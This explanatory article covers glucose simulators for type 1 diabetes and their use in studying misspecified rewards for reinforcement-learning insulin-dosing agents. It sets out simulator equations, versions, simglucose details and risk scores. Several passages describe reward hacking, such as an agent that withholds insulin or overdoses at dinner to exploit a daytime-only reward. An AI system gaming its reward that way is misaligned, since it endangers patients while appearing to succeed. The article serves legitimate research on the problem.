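# Type 1 diabetes glucose simulators as testbeds for misspecified insulin-dosing rewards

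## Insulin dosing, reinforcement learning and misspecified rewards

A type 1 diabetes glucose simulator is a computer model of how a person's blood glucose responds to food and injected insulin. Engineers use these simulators to test dosing algorithms before patients use them, and the US Food and Drug Administration accepts the best known, the UVA/Padova simulator, in place of some animal trials. Since 2022, AI safety researchers have also used them to study misspecified rewards, which are training goals that differ from what the designer actually wants. They train a dosing program on one goal, score it on another, and measure how far the two diverge. Insulin dosing is well suited to this research because a wrong dose does harm that anybody can recognise.

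### Why the dose is hard to get right

People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin because their immune system has destroyed the cells in the pancreas that produce it. Without insulin, glucose builds up in the blood, so they depend on insulin treatment for life. More than 9.5 million people were living with the disease in 2024, according to the International Diabetes Federation figures in *Complication Risk Classification in Children and Adolescents With Type 1 Diabetes*.

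Too little insulin leaves glucose too high: hyperglycaemia, above 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Most of the harm is slow. Years of it damage the blood vessels, including the small ones in the eye, and cardiovascular disease is the leading cause of death among people with type 1 diabetes, as *Therapeutic potential of anti-thymocyte globulin in type 1 diabetes* reports. (A complete lack of insulin is an emergency of its own, ketoacidosis, in which acids build up in the blood.)

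Too much insulin pushes glucose too low, which can cause harm quickly. Hypoglycaemia starts below 70 mg/dL, and a large overdose can cause profound hypoglycaemia, brain damage and death unless someone treats it promptly, according to Stephenson, van den Heuvel and colleagues (2022) in *Characteristics of fatal insulin overdoses*. *Brain Regulation of Cardiac Function during Hypoglycemia* attributes 6–10% of all deaths in people with type 1 diabetes to hypoglycaemia. That figure is uncertain because it is hard to prove that a low caused a particular death, as *Recommendations for recognizing, risk stratifying, treating, and managing children and adolescents* notes about young people who die unexpectedly in bed. Patients also may not feel a low coming. Bruttomesso, Petrie and colleagues (2026) report in *Challenges in and opportunities for individualising diabetes technology* that 20% to 40%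 of people with type 1 diabetes have impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia.

A closed-loop controller, or artificial pancreas, automates part of insulin dosing. A continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a sensor worn under the skin, reports glucose about every five minutes. The controller, an algorithm, uses each reading to set a dose, which a pump delivers, and then adjusts the dose as later readings show the effect. The pump gives basal insulin, a steady background dose, and bolus insulin, larger single doses for meals or to bring down high glucose.

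Closed-loop insulin delivery has two delays, which *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026) treats as the basic limit on current systems. The sensor sits in the fluid between cells, so its readings lag behind blood glucose whenever glucose changes quickly. Rapid-acting insulin takes 10–15 minutes to start working and one to two hours to reach its full effect. The US CDC gives similar timings and a total duration of two to four hours, while Merck Manuals' *Onset, Peak, and Duration of Action of Human Insulin Preparations* gives a duration of up to five hours.

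One day shows what this means. Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, write the standard clinical dose as

$$\text{dose} = \text{basal} + \frac{\text{carbohydrate}}{CR} + \frac{\text{glucose} - \text{target}}{CF}$$

where CR is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and CF is how far one unit lowers glucose. For one of their virtual patients, a 61-year-old adult, CR is 9.92 grams and CF is 35.7 mg/dL. Suppose this person eats 54 grams of carbohydrate at 07:00, 64 at noon and 76 at 18:00, which is roughly what the meal generator in the same paper produces for someone who burns 1,600 kilocalories a day at rest. Suppose also that glucose before breakfast is 155 and the target is 120. Breakfast then calls for 5.4 units for the food and 1 unit for the high reading. If glucose is on target before the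 other meals, lunch takes 6.5 units and dinner 7.7.

The breakfast bolus barely acts before 07:15, has its strongest effect between 08:00 and 09:00, and may still be lowering glucose at 11:00. A controller that uses only the current glucose reading doesn't account for this insulin. If glucose is 190 mg/dL at 08:00, the controller gives 2 more units to bring it down to 120, although the breakfast bolus would have done that anyway. The extra units lower glucose by another 70 mg/dL, and by late morning the patient is heading for 50. The error is made at 08:00 but doesn't show in the readings for another hour or two. Fox and colleagues guard against it by dropping the correction term whenever the person has eaten in the past three hours.

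Patients face the same trade-off. The usual advice is to inject 10 to 20 minutes before eating, and more aggressive dosing at meals leads to more frequent and more severe lows afterwards, as *Nano-Amounts of Glucagon Premixed With Fast-Acting Insulin Lispro* notes. The trade-off is also why most commercial systems are still hybrids, in which the user counts carbohydrates and gives the meal bolus by hand.

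### Dosing as a reinforcement-learning problem

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The method suits problems where the good or bad effects of an action appear later, as in the 08:00 situation above. Its terms apply fairly easily to insulin dosing.

| Term | Meaning | In Fox and colleagues' experiment |
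|---|---|---|
| State | Everything about the environment that bears on what happens next | 13 numbers inside the simulator that describe the patient's body |
| Observation | What the agent gets to see | The last four hours of CGM readings and insulin doses, 48 of each |
| Action | What the agent does at one step | The insulin dose for the next five minutes |
| Policy | The rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes | A neural network, one for each virtual patient |
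| Reward | The number the agent receives at each step | Minus a risk index, a formula that turns glucose into one number for clinical danger |
| Discount factor | The number, between 0 and 1, that multiplies a reward for each step of delay | 0.99 |
| Episode | One run from start to finish | Ten simulated days, in testing |

The agent does not observe meals here and has to infer them from the glucose trace. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) also uses the UVA/Padova simulator, but its agent sees recent carbohydrate intake and the time of day, acts every ten minutes, and controls only the basal rate.

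Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where R is the reward for taking action a in state s at step t, and γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99 and five-minute steps, a reward three hours away counts for about 70% of an immediate one, so an agent dosing at breakfast has good reason to care about a low before lunch. A reward one day away counts for less than 6%. Damage to the eyes in twenty years counts for nothing at all, unless the reward at each five-minute step already charges for it. The slow harm of high glucose therefore has to enter through a formula that somebody writes down beforehand.

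An RL agent's learned behavior depends on the actions available to it as well as on the reward formula. The reward is the only place where the designer specifies what the insulin should achieve, but *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) slightly overstates its influence in saying that it "dictates the entirety of the RL agent's learned behavior". Fox and colleagues had set up their agent so that half of its output range meant "no insulin". When they removed that half for one virtual patient and left the reward unchanged, the share of runs that ended in catastrophic failure (glucose below 5 mg/dL, where recovery is very unlikely) rose from 0% to 6.6%.

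### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

The true reward is the quantity the experimenter treats as the real goal and uses to score the trained agent. The proxy reward is the quantity the agent trains on instead. Designers use proxies because the real goal is hard to measure or optimise, and a proxy often works well enough. Reward hacking occurs when the agent gains proxy reward in a way that lowers the true reward.

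Lowers it compared with what? Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, answer with a reference policy, meaning an ordinary, acceptable controller. Their definition has two parts. The proxy must have a positive correlation with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Hacking then occurs when a policy π, optimised for the proxy, earns less true reward than the reference policy does:

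$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)$$

Here R is the true reward and J is the expected discounted sum from above, up to a constant factor.

The correlation condition excludes cases such as training an agent on the exact negative of the true reward. The true reward would fall, but nobody would say that the agent hacked a proxy, because it never had one. The condition is deliberately weak. It constrains the proxy only where the reference policy goes, and elsewhere the two rewards may differ by any amount. For example, a proxy might penalise spending on insulin. Under a sensible controller, spending tends to be highest after meals, when glucose is high, so low spending correlates with low risk and the proxy looks reasonable. An agent that optimises this proxy hard can simply stop giving insulin, which minimises spending but endangers the patient, in a region that the sensible controller never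 visited.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses the term "reward hacking" more loosely, for cases where a more capable agent earns more proxy reward but less true reward than a less capable one. A large network could meet this definition when compared with a small one and still beat the ordinary controller, in which case Laidlaw and colleagues would not call it hacking. Their stricter definition has the advantage of a fixed threshold, but whether an agent counts as hacking then depends on how good a controller the experimenter picked.

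### Three ways to get the reward wrong

Pan and colleagues sort misspecified rewards into misweighting, ontological errors and errors of scope, and explain all three with examples from road traffic. The insulin examples below are illustrations unless the text attributes them to a paper.

Misweighting occurs when the proxy has the right terms but the wrong weights. For example, the true reward might subtract 5 points for each hour below 70 mg/dL and 1 point for each hour above 180, while the proxy subtracts 1 point for either. Suppose one controller leaves the patient low for one hour a day and high for four, and a second leaves the patient low for two hours and high for two. The second controller scores better under the proxy, losing 4 points rather than 5, but worse under the true reward, losing 12 points rather than 9.

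An ontological misspecification replaces the goal with a different quantity. In traffic, a planner who wants short commutes might reward high average speed. For insulin, a designer might reward an average glucose close to 150 mg/dL, but a patient who spends half the day at 50 and half at 250 has that average without ever being in a safe range. Pan and colleagues' glucose experiment is also an ontological misspecification, with a measure of health risk as the proxy and the patient's expected treatment cost as the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use cost as the proxy and health risk as the true reward, and they also classify the misspecification as ontological.

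A reward has an error of scope when it measures the right thing over too small a domain. Pan and colleagues imagine a city that monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. A dosing reward that counted only the glucose readings between 07:00 and 21:00 would similarly let the agent push harm into the night. The agent could give 10 units of insulin for dinner when 7.7 would be enough, keep glucose flat in the early evening, and receive no penalty for the low that follows while the patient is asleep.

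The boundaries are not sharp, because a proxy that omits a term could also be called a misweighting that gives the term zero weight. Pan and colleagues class a pandemic-policy reward that ignores political cost as ontological, and one that gives too little weight to health as misweighted. The reward that counted only daytime readings could likewise be described as giving nighttime readings zero weight. The labels are most useful as a checklist for a designer, who can ask whether a reward has the right weights, measures the quantity that matters, and covers all the hours and patients it should.

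### Why use a simulator

Outside a simulator, designers use a proxy reward because the true reward is usually available only years later, in fragments, or not at all. A simulator provides the exact blood glucose and insulin dose at every step, so the experimenter can compute both rewards throughout the same run and see when they diverge. The experimenter can also rerun the same patient with the same meals and sensor noise under another policy, so that a difference in outcome comes from the dosing.

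In a simulator, an agent can fail without harming a real patient, and it often does fail. Fox and colleagues used 16.5 simulated years of a single patient's life to train one policy from scratch. When they stopped training before the 50th of its 300 rounds, more than 17% of test runs ended in catastrophic failure, even though they had designed the reward to keep the patient safe. Experiments on misspecified rewards train agents on a reward that the experimenter expects to be wrong, which no ethics board would allow on people.

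## Setting up the simulator and its virtual patients

A simulated trial of a dosing algorithm needs models of the patient's body, the glucose sensor and the pump, as well as a controller to test. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes the original UVA/Padova simulator, which the universities of Virginia and Padova built together. The simulator supplies the three models but not the controller. It uses a set of differential equations to calculate how a dose affects the patient.

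### The model, followed through one breakfast

The patient model has 13 state variables, the same 13 numbers that Fox and colleagues treat as the state in their experiment.

| Symbol | What it holds | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| $Q_{sto1}$ | Solid food in the stomach, counted as glucose | mg |
| $Q_{sto2}$ | Liquefied food in the stomach | mg |
| $Q_{gut}$ | Glucose in the intestine | mg |
| $G_p$ | Glucose in plasma and in tissues that exchange with it quickly | mg/kg |
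| $G_t$ | Glucose in slower tissues such as muscle and fat | mg/kg |
| $I_{sc1}$ | Insulin under the skin, still in clusters of molecules | pmol/kg |
| $I_{sc2}$ | Insulin under the skin, as single molecules | pmol/kg |
| $I_l$ | Insulin in the liver | pmol/kg |
| $I_p$ | Insulin in plasma | pmol/kg |
| $I'$ | Insulin signal on its way to affecting the liver | pmol/L |
| $X_L$ | Delayed insulin action on the liver | pmol/L |
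| $X$ | Insulin action on glucose uptake by tissues | pmol/L |
| $G_s$ | Glucose in the fluid under the skin, where the sensor sits | mg/dL |

The example here is the breakfast from the previous section, 54 grams of carbohydrate with a 5.4-unit bolus at 07:00, eaten by a patient who weighs 80 kg. Before the meal, a basal infusion holds glucose steady at the patient's basal level, $G_b$. The equations below come from Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, without the terms they added in 2013. A dot over a symbol means its rate of change per minute.

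The food passes through two stomach compartments and one for the gut:

$$\begin{aligned}
\dot Q_{sto1} &= -k_{gri}\,Q_{sto1} + D\,\delta(t)\\
\dot Q_{sto2} &= k_{gri}\,Q_{sto1} - k_{empt}\,Q_{sto2}\\
\dot Q_{gut} &= k_{empt}\,Q_{sto2} - k_{abs}\,Q_{gut}\\
R_a &= \frac{f\,k_{abs}\,Q_{gut}}{BW}
\end{aligned}$$

$D$ is the meal size in milligrams, and the impulse $\delta(t)$ puts the whole meal into the stomach at once, so $Q_{sto1}$ jumps by 54,000 mg at 07:00. The rate constants $k_{gri}$, $k_{empt}$ and $k_{abs}$ govern grinding, stomach emptying and absorption. $R_a$ is the rate at which glucose from the meal appears in plasma, $f$ is the fraction of absorbed glucose that reaches plasma, and $BW$ is body weight.

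Stomach emptying is the only nonlinear step. Its rate depends on how much food the stomach holds in total, $Q_{sto} = Q_{sto1} + Q_{sto2}$:

$$k_{empt} = k_{min} + \frac{k_{max}-k_{min}}{2}\Big\{\tanh[\alpha(Q_{sto}-bD)] - \tanh[\beta(Q_{sto}-cD)] + 2\Big\}$$

The stomach empties at close to the maximum rate $k_{max}$ when it is full, slows towards $k_{min}$ partway through the meal, and speeds up again when it is nearly empty. The fractions $b$ and $c$ set where those changes happen, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how sharp they are.

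The glucose then enters plasma and spreads into the slower tissues:

$$\begin{aligned}
\dot G_p &= EGP + R_a - U_{ii} - E - k_1 G_p + k_2 G_t\\
\dot G_t &= -U_{id} + k_1 G_p - k_2 G_t\\
G &= G_p / V_G
\end{aligned}$$

$EGP$ is endogenous glucose production, the glucose that the body makes, mostly in the liver. $U_{ii}$ is the constant, insulin-independent uptake by the brain and red blood cells, and $U_{id}$ is the insulin-dependent uptake. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ set the rates of exchange between the two compartments, and $V_G$ is the volume that converts an amount of glucose into the concentration $G$. $E$ is glucose loss through the kidneys, which equals $k_{e1}(G_p - k_{e2})$ when $G_p$ is above the threshold $k_{e2}$ and zero otherwise. The constant $k_{e1}$ is the filtration rate.

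If $f$ is 0.9 and $V_G$ is 1.9 decilitres per kilogram, the breakfast carries enough glucose to raise the plasma concentration by about 320 mg/dL, supposing that it all stayed there. The bolus has to prevent most of that rise, and it starts from under the skin:

$$\begin{aligned}
\dot I_{sc1} &= -(k_d + k_{a1})\,I_{sc1} + IIR\\
\dot I_{sc2} &= k_d\,I_{sc1} - k_{a2}\,I_{sc2}\\
R_{ai} &= k_{a1}\,I_{sc1} + k_{a2}\,I_{sc2}
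\end{aligned}$$

$IIR$ is the pump's infusion rate, the only term in the equations that the controller sets. Clusters of insulin break up into single molecules at rate $k_d$. The clusters reach plasma at rate $k_{a1}$ and the single molecules at rate $k_{a2}$, and their combined flow is the rate of appearance $R_{ai}$. With example values of 0.0164 for $k_d$, 0.0018 for $k_{a1}$ and 0.0182 for $k_{a2}$, all per minute, $R_{ai}$ peaks about 50 minutes after the injection. At 08:00, two thirds of the bolus (3.6 of the 5.4 units) is still under the skin. The naive controller in the previous section did not count this insulin when it gave two more units at that time.

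Once absorbed, insulin moves between plasma and the liver:

$$\begin{aligned}
\dot I_p &= -(m_2+m_4)\,I_p + m_1 I_l + R_{ai}\\
\dot I_l &= -(m_1+m_3)\,I_l + m_2 I_p\\
I &= I_p / V_I
\end{aligned}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are exchange rates, $m_3$ and $m_4$ are the rates at which the liver and the rest of the body break insulin down, and $V_I$ is the volume that gives the plasma concentration $I$.

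Even then the insulin does not act at once:

$$\begin{aligned}
\dot I' &= -k_i\,(I' - I)\\
\dot X_L &= -k_i\,(X_L - I')\\
EGP &= k_{p1} - k_{p2}G_p - k_{p3}X_L\\
\dot X &= -p_{2U}X + p_{2U}(I - I_b)\\
U_{id} &= \frac{(V_{m0} + V_{mx}X)\,G_t}{K_{m0}+G_t}
\end{aligned}$$

The liver releases less glucose as $X_L$ rises, and $X_L$ follows plasma insulin through two delays that average $1/k_i$ each. The constant $k_{p1}$ is glucose production at zero glucose and zero insulin, $k_{p2}$ is how strongly glucose itself suppresses production, and $k_{p3}$ is the liver's sensitivity to insulin. Muscle and fat respond to $X$, which follows the excess of insulin over its basal level $I_b$ with a delay of $1/p_{2U}$. $V_{m0}$ sets their glucose uptake at basal insulin, and $V_{mx}$ sets how strongly uptake responds to insulin above that level. The constant $K_{m0}$ makes uptake level off when tissue glucose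 is high.

The last state variable is the sensor site:

$$\dot G_s = \frac{1}{T_s}(G - G_s)$$

$G_s$ lags blood glucose by about 20 mg/dL when the time constant $T_s$ is ten minutes and blood glucose is rising by 2 mg/dL a minute. The sensor model then adds calibration error and noise. Consecutive errors in real sensors are correlated, so Kovatchev and colleagues used autocorrelated noise. About 67% of their simulated errors were within 10 mg/dL, compared with 69% of the errors from 56 real sensors of one brand.

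The delays add up. In an extreme case, Kovatchev and colleagues simulated a broken pump that empties its 300-unit reservoir at 150 units an hour into patients whose glucose is steady at 110 mg/dL. Glucose takes 37.5 minutes to fall to 70 mg/dL in a patient at the 99th percentile for insulin sensitivity, and more than two hours in a patient in the lowest tenth.

### Where the virtual patients come from

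All virtual patients share these equations. Each patient is one set of values for the model's 26 free parameters, of which the two insulin sensitivities, $k_{p3}$ and $V_{mx}$, matter most, according to *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments* (Visentin, 2016).

The values trace back to 204 people without diabetes, who ate a meal while researchers followed three isotope-labelled forms of glucose through their bodies. The labels let the researchers estimate separately how fast glucose arrived from the gut, how fast the liver made it, and how fast tissues used it. Separate estimates matter because many combinations of constants can reproduce the same blood glucose curve. A model fitted to the curve alone could overestimate both how much glucose the liver makes and how much the muscles take up, and these errors would cancel out until the insulin dose changed.

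The first virtual patients with type 1 diabetes are largely an informed extrapolation from healthy people. The developers replaced the pancreas's insulin secretion with the equations for injected insulin. They also shifted some averages, for instance by raising the liver's basal glucose production, but kept the spread and correlations from the healthy group. They made children more sensitive to insulin than adults, and adolescents less sensitive, then randomly drew 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children from the resulting distributions.

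### The 2008, 2013 and 2018 versions

Kovatchev and colleagues found that the 2008 version reproduced the distribution of correction factors in real patients, glucose traces from children in a clinical study, and moderate lows that researchers had induced in adults. They also tested PID control, which reacts to the current error, past error and how fast the error is changing. In the simulator, it gave too much insulin after meals and caused lows a few hours later, as a similar controller had done in patients.

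The 2008 equations have a weakness at low glucose, however. In a real body, low glucose can trigger glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver release more of it. Insulin also acts more strongly on the tissues once glucose has dropped. The first effect pulls glucose back up and the second pushes it further down. The 2013 version has both:

$$\begin{aligned}
EGP &= k_{p1} - k_{p2}G_p - k_{p3}X_L + \xi X_H\\
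U_{id} &= \frac{[V_{m0} + V_{mx}X(1 + r_1\,risk)]\,G_t}{K_{m0}+G_t}
\end{aligned}$$

$X_H$ is the delayed action of glucagon and $\xi$ is the liver's response to it. The term $risk$ is zero at or above basal glucose, grows as glucose falls, and stops growing at 60 mg/dL. The parameter $r_1$ scales its effect. Additional equations model how much glucagon the pancreas releases, and this release weakens the longer a patient has had diabetes.

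Dalla Man and colleagues tested the new uptake term on data from 32 people with type 1 diabetes, in whom researchers had lowered glucose to 50 mg/dL. A simplified model with this term, but without glucagon, fitted the readings down to 60 mg/dL. Below that, it predicted glucose lower than the measured values, as one would expect of a model without the hormonal response that raises low glucose.

The 2013 version also has different patients. Its developers discarded implausible ones, such as an adult for whom one unit of insulin covers more than 30 grams of carbohydrate, and lowered the average basal glucose from about 140 to 120 mg/dL because that was closer to the target in their trials. They also changed how they calculate the carbohydrate ratio, whose adult mean rose from 10.5 to 15.9 grams per unit. With these mean ratios, the dose for the 54-gram breakfast is 5.1 units in the 2008 version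 and 3.4 in the 2013 version.

Visentin compared the 2008 and 2013 versions of the simulator with clinical data from 24 adults with type 1 diabetes, using 96 glucose traces after dinner or breakfast. He gave each real person's meal and insulin to all 100 virtual adults and kept the one whose glucose matched best. At normal and high glucose, over 99% of points in both versions were accurate or harmlessly wrong. At low glucose, this fell to 86% for the 2013 version and 41% for the 2008 version. The real patients had 37 hypoglycaemic events, while the matched virtual patients had 32 in the 2013 version and 19 in the 2008 version.

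This test is lenient because it uses the best match out of 100 virtual adults. It shows that someone in the population behaves like the real patient after one meal, but it does not show that the simulator can predict what a particular patient will do. Visentin could not find a single virtual adult who matched the same person at both dinner and breakfast. He then fitted the 2013 equations to 141 longer traces from 47 patients, and got a good fit only after letting food absorption and insulin sensitivity change between meals.

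That result points to the other large gap in the early versions. Their constants never change, so the same meal produces the same glucose curve at any hour, as *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* notes. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018), in *UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*, let insulin sensitivity vary over the day. They also added the dawn phenomenon, a rise in glucose in the early morning, along with newer models of insulin absorption and sensor error. (Some papers call this version S2017.)

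The daily patterns of insulin sensitivity are based on only 20 patients, whom Visentin's earlier work had sorted into seven patterns. On average, the patients were less sensitive to insulin at breakfast than later in the day, but the difference was not statistically significant. Visentin tested the model by simulating the same 20-patient study he had derived it from, which checks its consistency but gives little evidence of how well it would fit new patients. Visentin and colleagues report that the 2018 version reproduces the within-day glucose variation seen in clinical data.

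*In silico design and validation of a time-varying PID controller* adds day-to-day variation by multiplying each patient's sensitivity at each meal by a new random factor every day, usually between 0.6 and 1.4. A controller that has memorised a patient's ideal breakfast dose could stay correct indefinitely in the 2008 version, but it will be wrong on most mornings in this setup.

| | 2008 | 2013 | 2018 |
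|---|---|---|---|
| Glucagon response to lows | No | Yes | Yes |
| Insulin acts more strongly at low glucose | No | Yes | Yes |
| Insulin sensitivity over the day | Constant | Constant | Varies |
| Dawn phenomenon | No | No | Yes |
| Scenario its developers consider valid | One meal | One meal | One day |

### What the FDA accepted

In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in the preclinical testing of closed-loop controllers. Three months later it allowed a clinical trial with simulation as the only evidence of the controller's safety and effectiveness. The FDA accepted the revised version of the simulator in 2013. Dalla Man and colleagues state that both acceptances cover only a single-meal scenario, and that simulations of several meals are possible but "would not be realistic" because the simulator's constants do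 not vary.

The phrase "FDA-approved simulator" overstates what acceptance means. In 2009, the developers said it was premature to claim an approval label. They also warned that good performance in simulation does not guarantee good performance in a person, and that simulation is a prerequisite for clinical trials, not a replacement for them. Simulation can rule out bad controllers cheaply and test controllers in situations too dangerous to try on people.

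The FDA's acceptance of the simulator does not certify a reinforcement-learning agent trained in it. The agent is what is being tested, and it would need its own evidence and permission before being used on a patient. The acceptance also does not extend to other people's versions of the simulator. The FDA reviewed a particular program with a particular population of virtual patients, and a rewrite in another language is a different program even if every equation is copied correctly. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* blurs this distinction by running its experiments on the Python version and supporting that choice with the original's FDA status and "extremely high clinical relevance and reliability".

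### What the 2008 equations leave out

Most reinforcement-learning work uses the Python version, which follows the 2008 equations, so their omissions deserve a list of their own:

- glucagon, and the other hormones that raise glucose during a low, in stress or in illness;
- the stronger action of insulin at low glucose;
- changes in insulin sensitivity within a day or between days, and the dawn phenomenon;
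- physical exercise, which the 2013 version also lacks;
- the fat, protein and fibre in a meal, since the equations take only grams of carbohydrate;
- ketones, so a patient without insulin gets high glucose but never ketoacidosis;
- any consequence of extreme glucose, such as a seizure, coma or death;
- behaviour, such as eating something sweet when a low comes on, unless the experimenter writes it into the meal schedule.

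Agents can exploit several of these gaps, which also affect how far to trust a measured harm. Visentin's comparison suggests that the 2008 version produces too few lows under ordinary treatment. Under a large insulin overdose, it may well exaggerate lows instead, because it has no glucagon response to slow the fall in glucose. An experiment on a badly chosen reward is likely to push virtual patients into this overdose region, where the equations have the least support.

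### simglucose

The original simulator runs in MATLAB, a commercial programming environment. According to *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems*, the distributed version comes with 10 virtual adults, 10 adolescents and 10 children by default. It also requires the controller to be a block in Simulink, MATLAB's graphical simulation tool, which is awkward for anyone training neural networks in Python. For this reason, *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* uses an open-source version instead.

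That open-source version is *simglucose* (Xie, 2018), a Python reimplementation of the 2008 simulator "for research purpose only", with 30 virtual patients in the same three groups of ten. Each simulation combines a patient, such as adult#001, with a sensor, a pump and a meal scenario. The sensor is named after a real device, such as the Dexcom or Guardian RT, and has a seed that fixes its noise. The pump can be the Insulet, for example. The meal scenario is either random, with its own seed, or a fixed list of times and amounts. One example in the documentation has 45 grams at 07:00, 70 at noon, 15 at 16:00, 80 at 18:00 and 10 at 23:00. The package includes a basal-bolus controller and a PID controller for comparison.

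For reinforcement learning, simglucose follows the conventions of Gym, a standard interface between agents and environments. The observation is a sensor reading, the default reward is the fall in a risk index since the last step, and the action is a single number, the basal rate. Ordinary simglucose controllers return a basal rate and a bolus separately, but a Gym agent has to produce a bolus by briefly raising the basal rate. To deliver 5.4 units in one five-minute step, it must set the rate to about 65 units an hour. Capping the rate at a typical basal value therefore prevents the agent from delivering meal boluses, whatever reward is used.

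The agent also receives extra information with each step, and since September 2018 this has included the patient's full internal state. An agent that reads this state has access to the amounts of insulin under the skin and food in the stomach, which are unavailable to any real controller. Papers should therefore list exactly which inputs the agent received.

An episode ends when the environment returns a flag named "done". Xie's documentation for release 0.2.11 explains the flag but gives no glucose limits for it, so experimenters have to look them up in the source code of their installed release. The limits matter because harm that would occur after an episode ends never enters the score. *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment* ends an episode when glucose is below 36 or above 350 mg/dL, on the ground that values outside this range are unphysical, while Fox and colleagues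 count a catastrophic failure only below 5 mg/dL. A run that sinks to 20 mg/dL and stays there for hours would end under the first rule as soon as glucose fell below 36, but would continue under the second.

The *simglucose* documentation asks users to cite version 0.2.1, but 0.2.11 made up 97% of recent downloads on pepy.tech's *simglucose* page, so researchers can follow this advice and cite a version they never ran. Xie also warns that the packaged version may differ slightly from the one in the public code repository. Ecosyste.ms' *simglucose* page lists no formal releases in that repository, so anyone who installs from it should record the exact commit. Old results may also not be reproducible, because a 2021 update fixed problems with random seeds and a 2023 update fixed the risk index calculation for newer versions of a numerical library.

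A more serious gap is that Xie's documentation reports no comparison between simglucose and the original simulator, and there seems to be no published one. The evidence that the original resembles real patients therefore applies to simglucose only if the Python code reproduces the original accurately, which users mostly assume. The same uncertainty applies to simulators derived from simglucose, such as GluCoEnv, which rebuilds the 30 patients to run on graphics processors.

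Anyone with both programs could easily compare them directly. The equations are deterministic, so with sensor noise switched off and the same constants, the same patient, meal and insulin should give the same glucose curve in each. Some partial checks don't require the original. A fasting patient's glucose should stay level on the correct basal rate, and the glucose that appears in plasma after a meal should add up to the carbohydrate eaten times $f$. The 2008 developers defined the carbohydrate ratio by the largest bolus that keeps glucose above 95% of its fasting value after 50 grams of carbohydrate, so a user can also give each patient that meal and bolus and check that glucose stays above the limit. Failing any of these tests would reveal a bug before an agent finds it, but passing them would not show that a virtual patient resembles a real one.

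### What an experiment has to report

A description of the setup starts with the simulator's version, the software release and any changes to the code, because "the UVA/Padova simulator" could mean a model with or without glucagon, and with or without a daily rhythm. It then lists the patients by name, which is practical with only thirty. It also includes whether the agent trained on one patient or many, since simglucose accepts a list of patients and draws one at random at each reset.

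A paper should report the times, sizes and randomness of meals, and whether the agent gets advance notice of them. If the simulated patient eats the same breakfast at 07:00 every day, the agent can learn to dose for it at 06:40 without detecting a meal. The paper should also report the sensor's device model and seeds, and whether the reward uses the noisy reading or the true blood glucose, since one can be below 70 mg/dL while the other is above it.

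The simulator's time step affects how much weight an agent gives to later rewards, because discounting works per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward three hours away has a weight of 70% with five-minute steps but 55% with three-minute steps. Shortening the sensor's sampling interval can therefore make an agent give less weight to low glucose after a meal, even if the reward function stays the same.

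Episode length also affects what the agent can learn. Xie's examples run for 100 or 200 five-minute steps, or about 8 and 17 hours. An eight-hour episode that starts at midnight includes breakfast but not lunch or dinner. Longer episodes can include those meals, but they go further beyond the single meal for which the FDA accepted the 2008 model. Fox and colleagues' tests run for ten simulated days, which shows how a policy handles varying meals in a virtual patient whose physiology stays the same.

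## Choosing the clinical score for blood glucose

To compare the harm done by two dosing policies, an experimenter has to reduce each simulated glucose curve to a number. Average glucose is a poor choice because lows and highs cancel out. Average distance from a target is better, but it counts a drop below the target the same as an equal rise above it, even though the drop is usually more dangerous.

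Blood glucose meters read from about 20 to 600 mg/dL. Lows take up 50 mg/dL of that range (20 to 70) and highs take up 420 (180 to 600). The midpoint is 310, far above any level a doctor would aim for. If each reading is penalized by its squared distance from 112.5 mg/dL, a reading of 250 gets a penalty of 18,906, almost five times the 3,906 for a reading of 50, although the patient at 50 is the one who needs help now. High readings also dominate the standard deviation, which barely responds to lows, so Kovatchev (2012), in *Diabetes Technology*, advises against using it.

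Low blood glucose also becomes dangerous sooner than high blood glucose. *Risk Analysis of Blood Glucose Data* (Kovatchev, Straume and colleagues, 2000) points out that an untreated low can quickly become severe hypoglycaemia, in which patients need somebody else's help. Correcting the lopsided scale doesn't account for this difference, and the two risk formulas that reinforcement-learning papers use most differ mainly in how much extra weight they give to lows.

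### Deriving the Kovatchev risk

Kovatchev and colleagues start by stretching the low end of the scale and squeezing the high end. A logarithm does roughly this, since the step from 100 down to 50 becomes as large as the step from 100 up to 200. They allow some adjustment with three constants:

$$f(g) = \gamma\left[(\ln g)^{\alpha} - \beta\right]$$

Here $g$ is glucose in mg/dL. Two requirements fix $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The ends of the meter's range must lie equally far from zero on the new scale, and so must the ends of the target range:

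$$f(600) = -f(20), \qquad f(180) = -f(70)$$

Writing these out, $\gamma$ cancels and leaves

$$(\ln 600)^{\alpha} + (\ln 20)^{\alpha} = (\ln 180)^{\alpha} + (\ln 70)^{\alpha} = 2\beta$$

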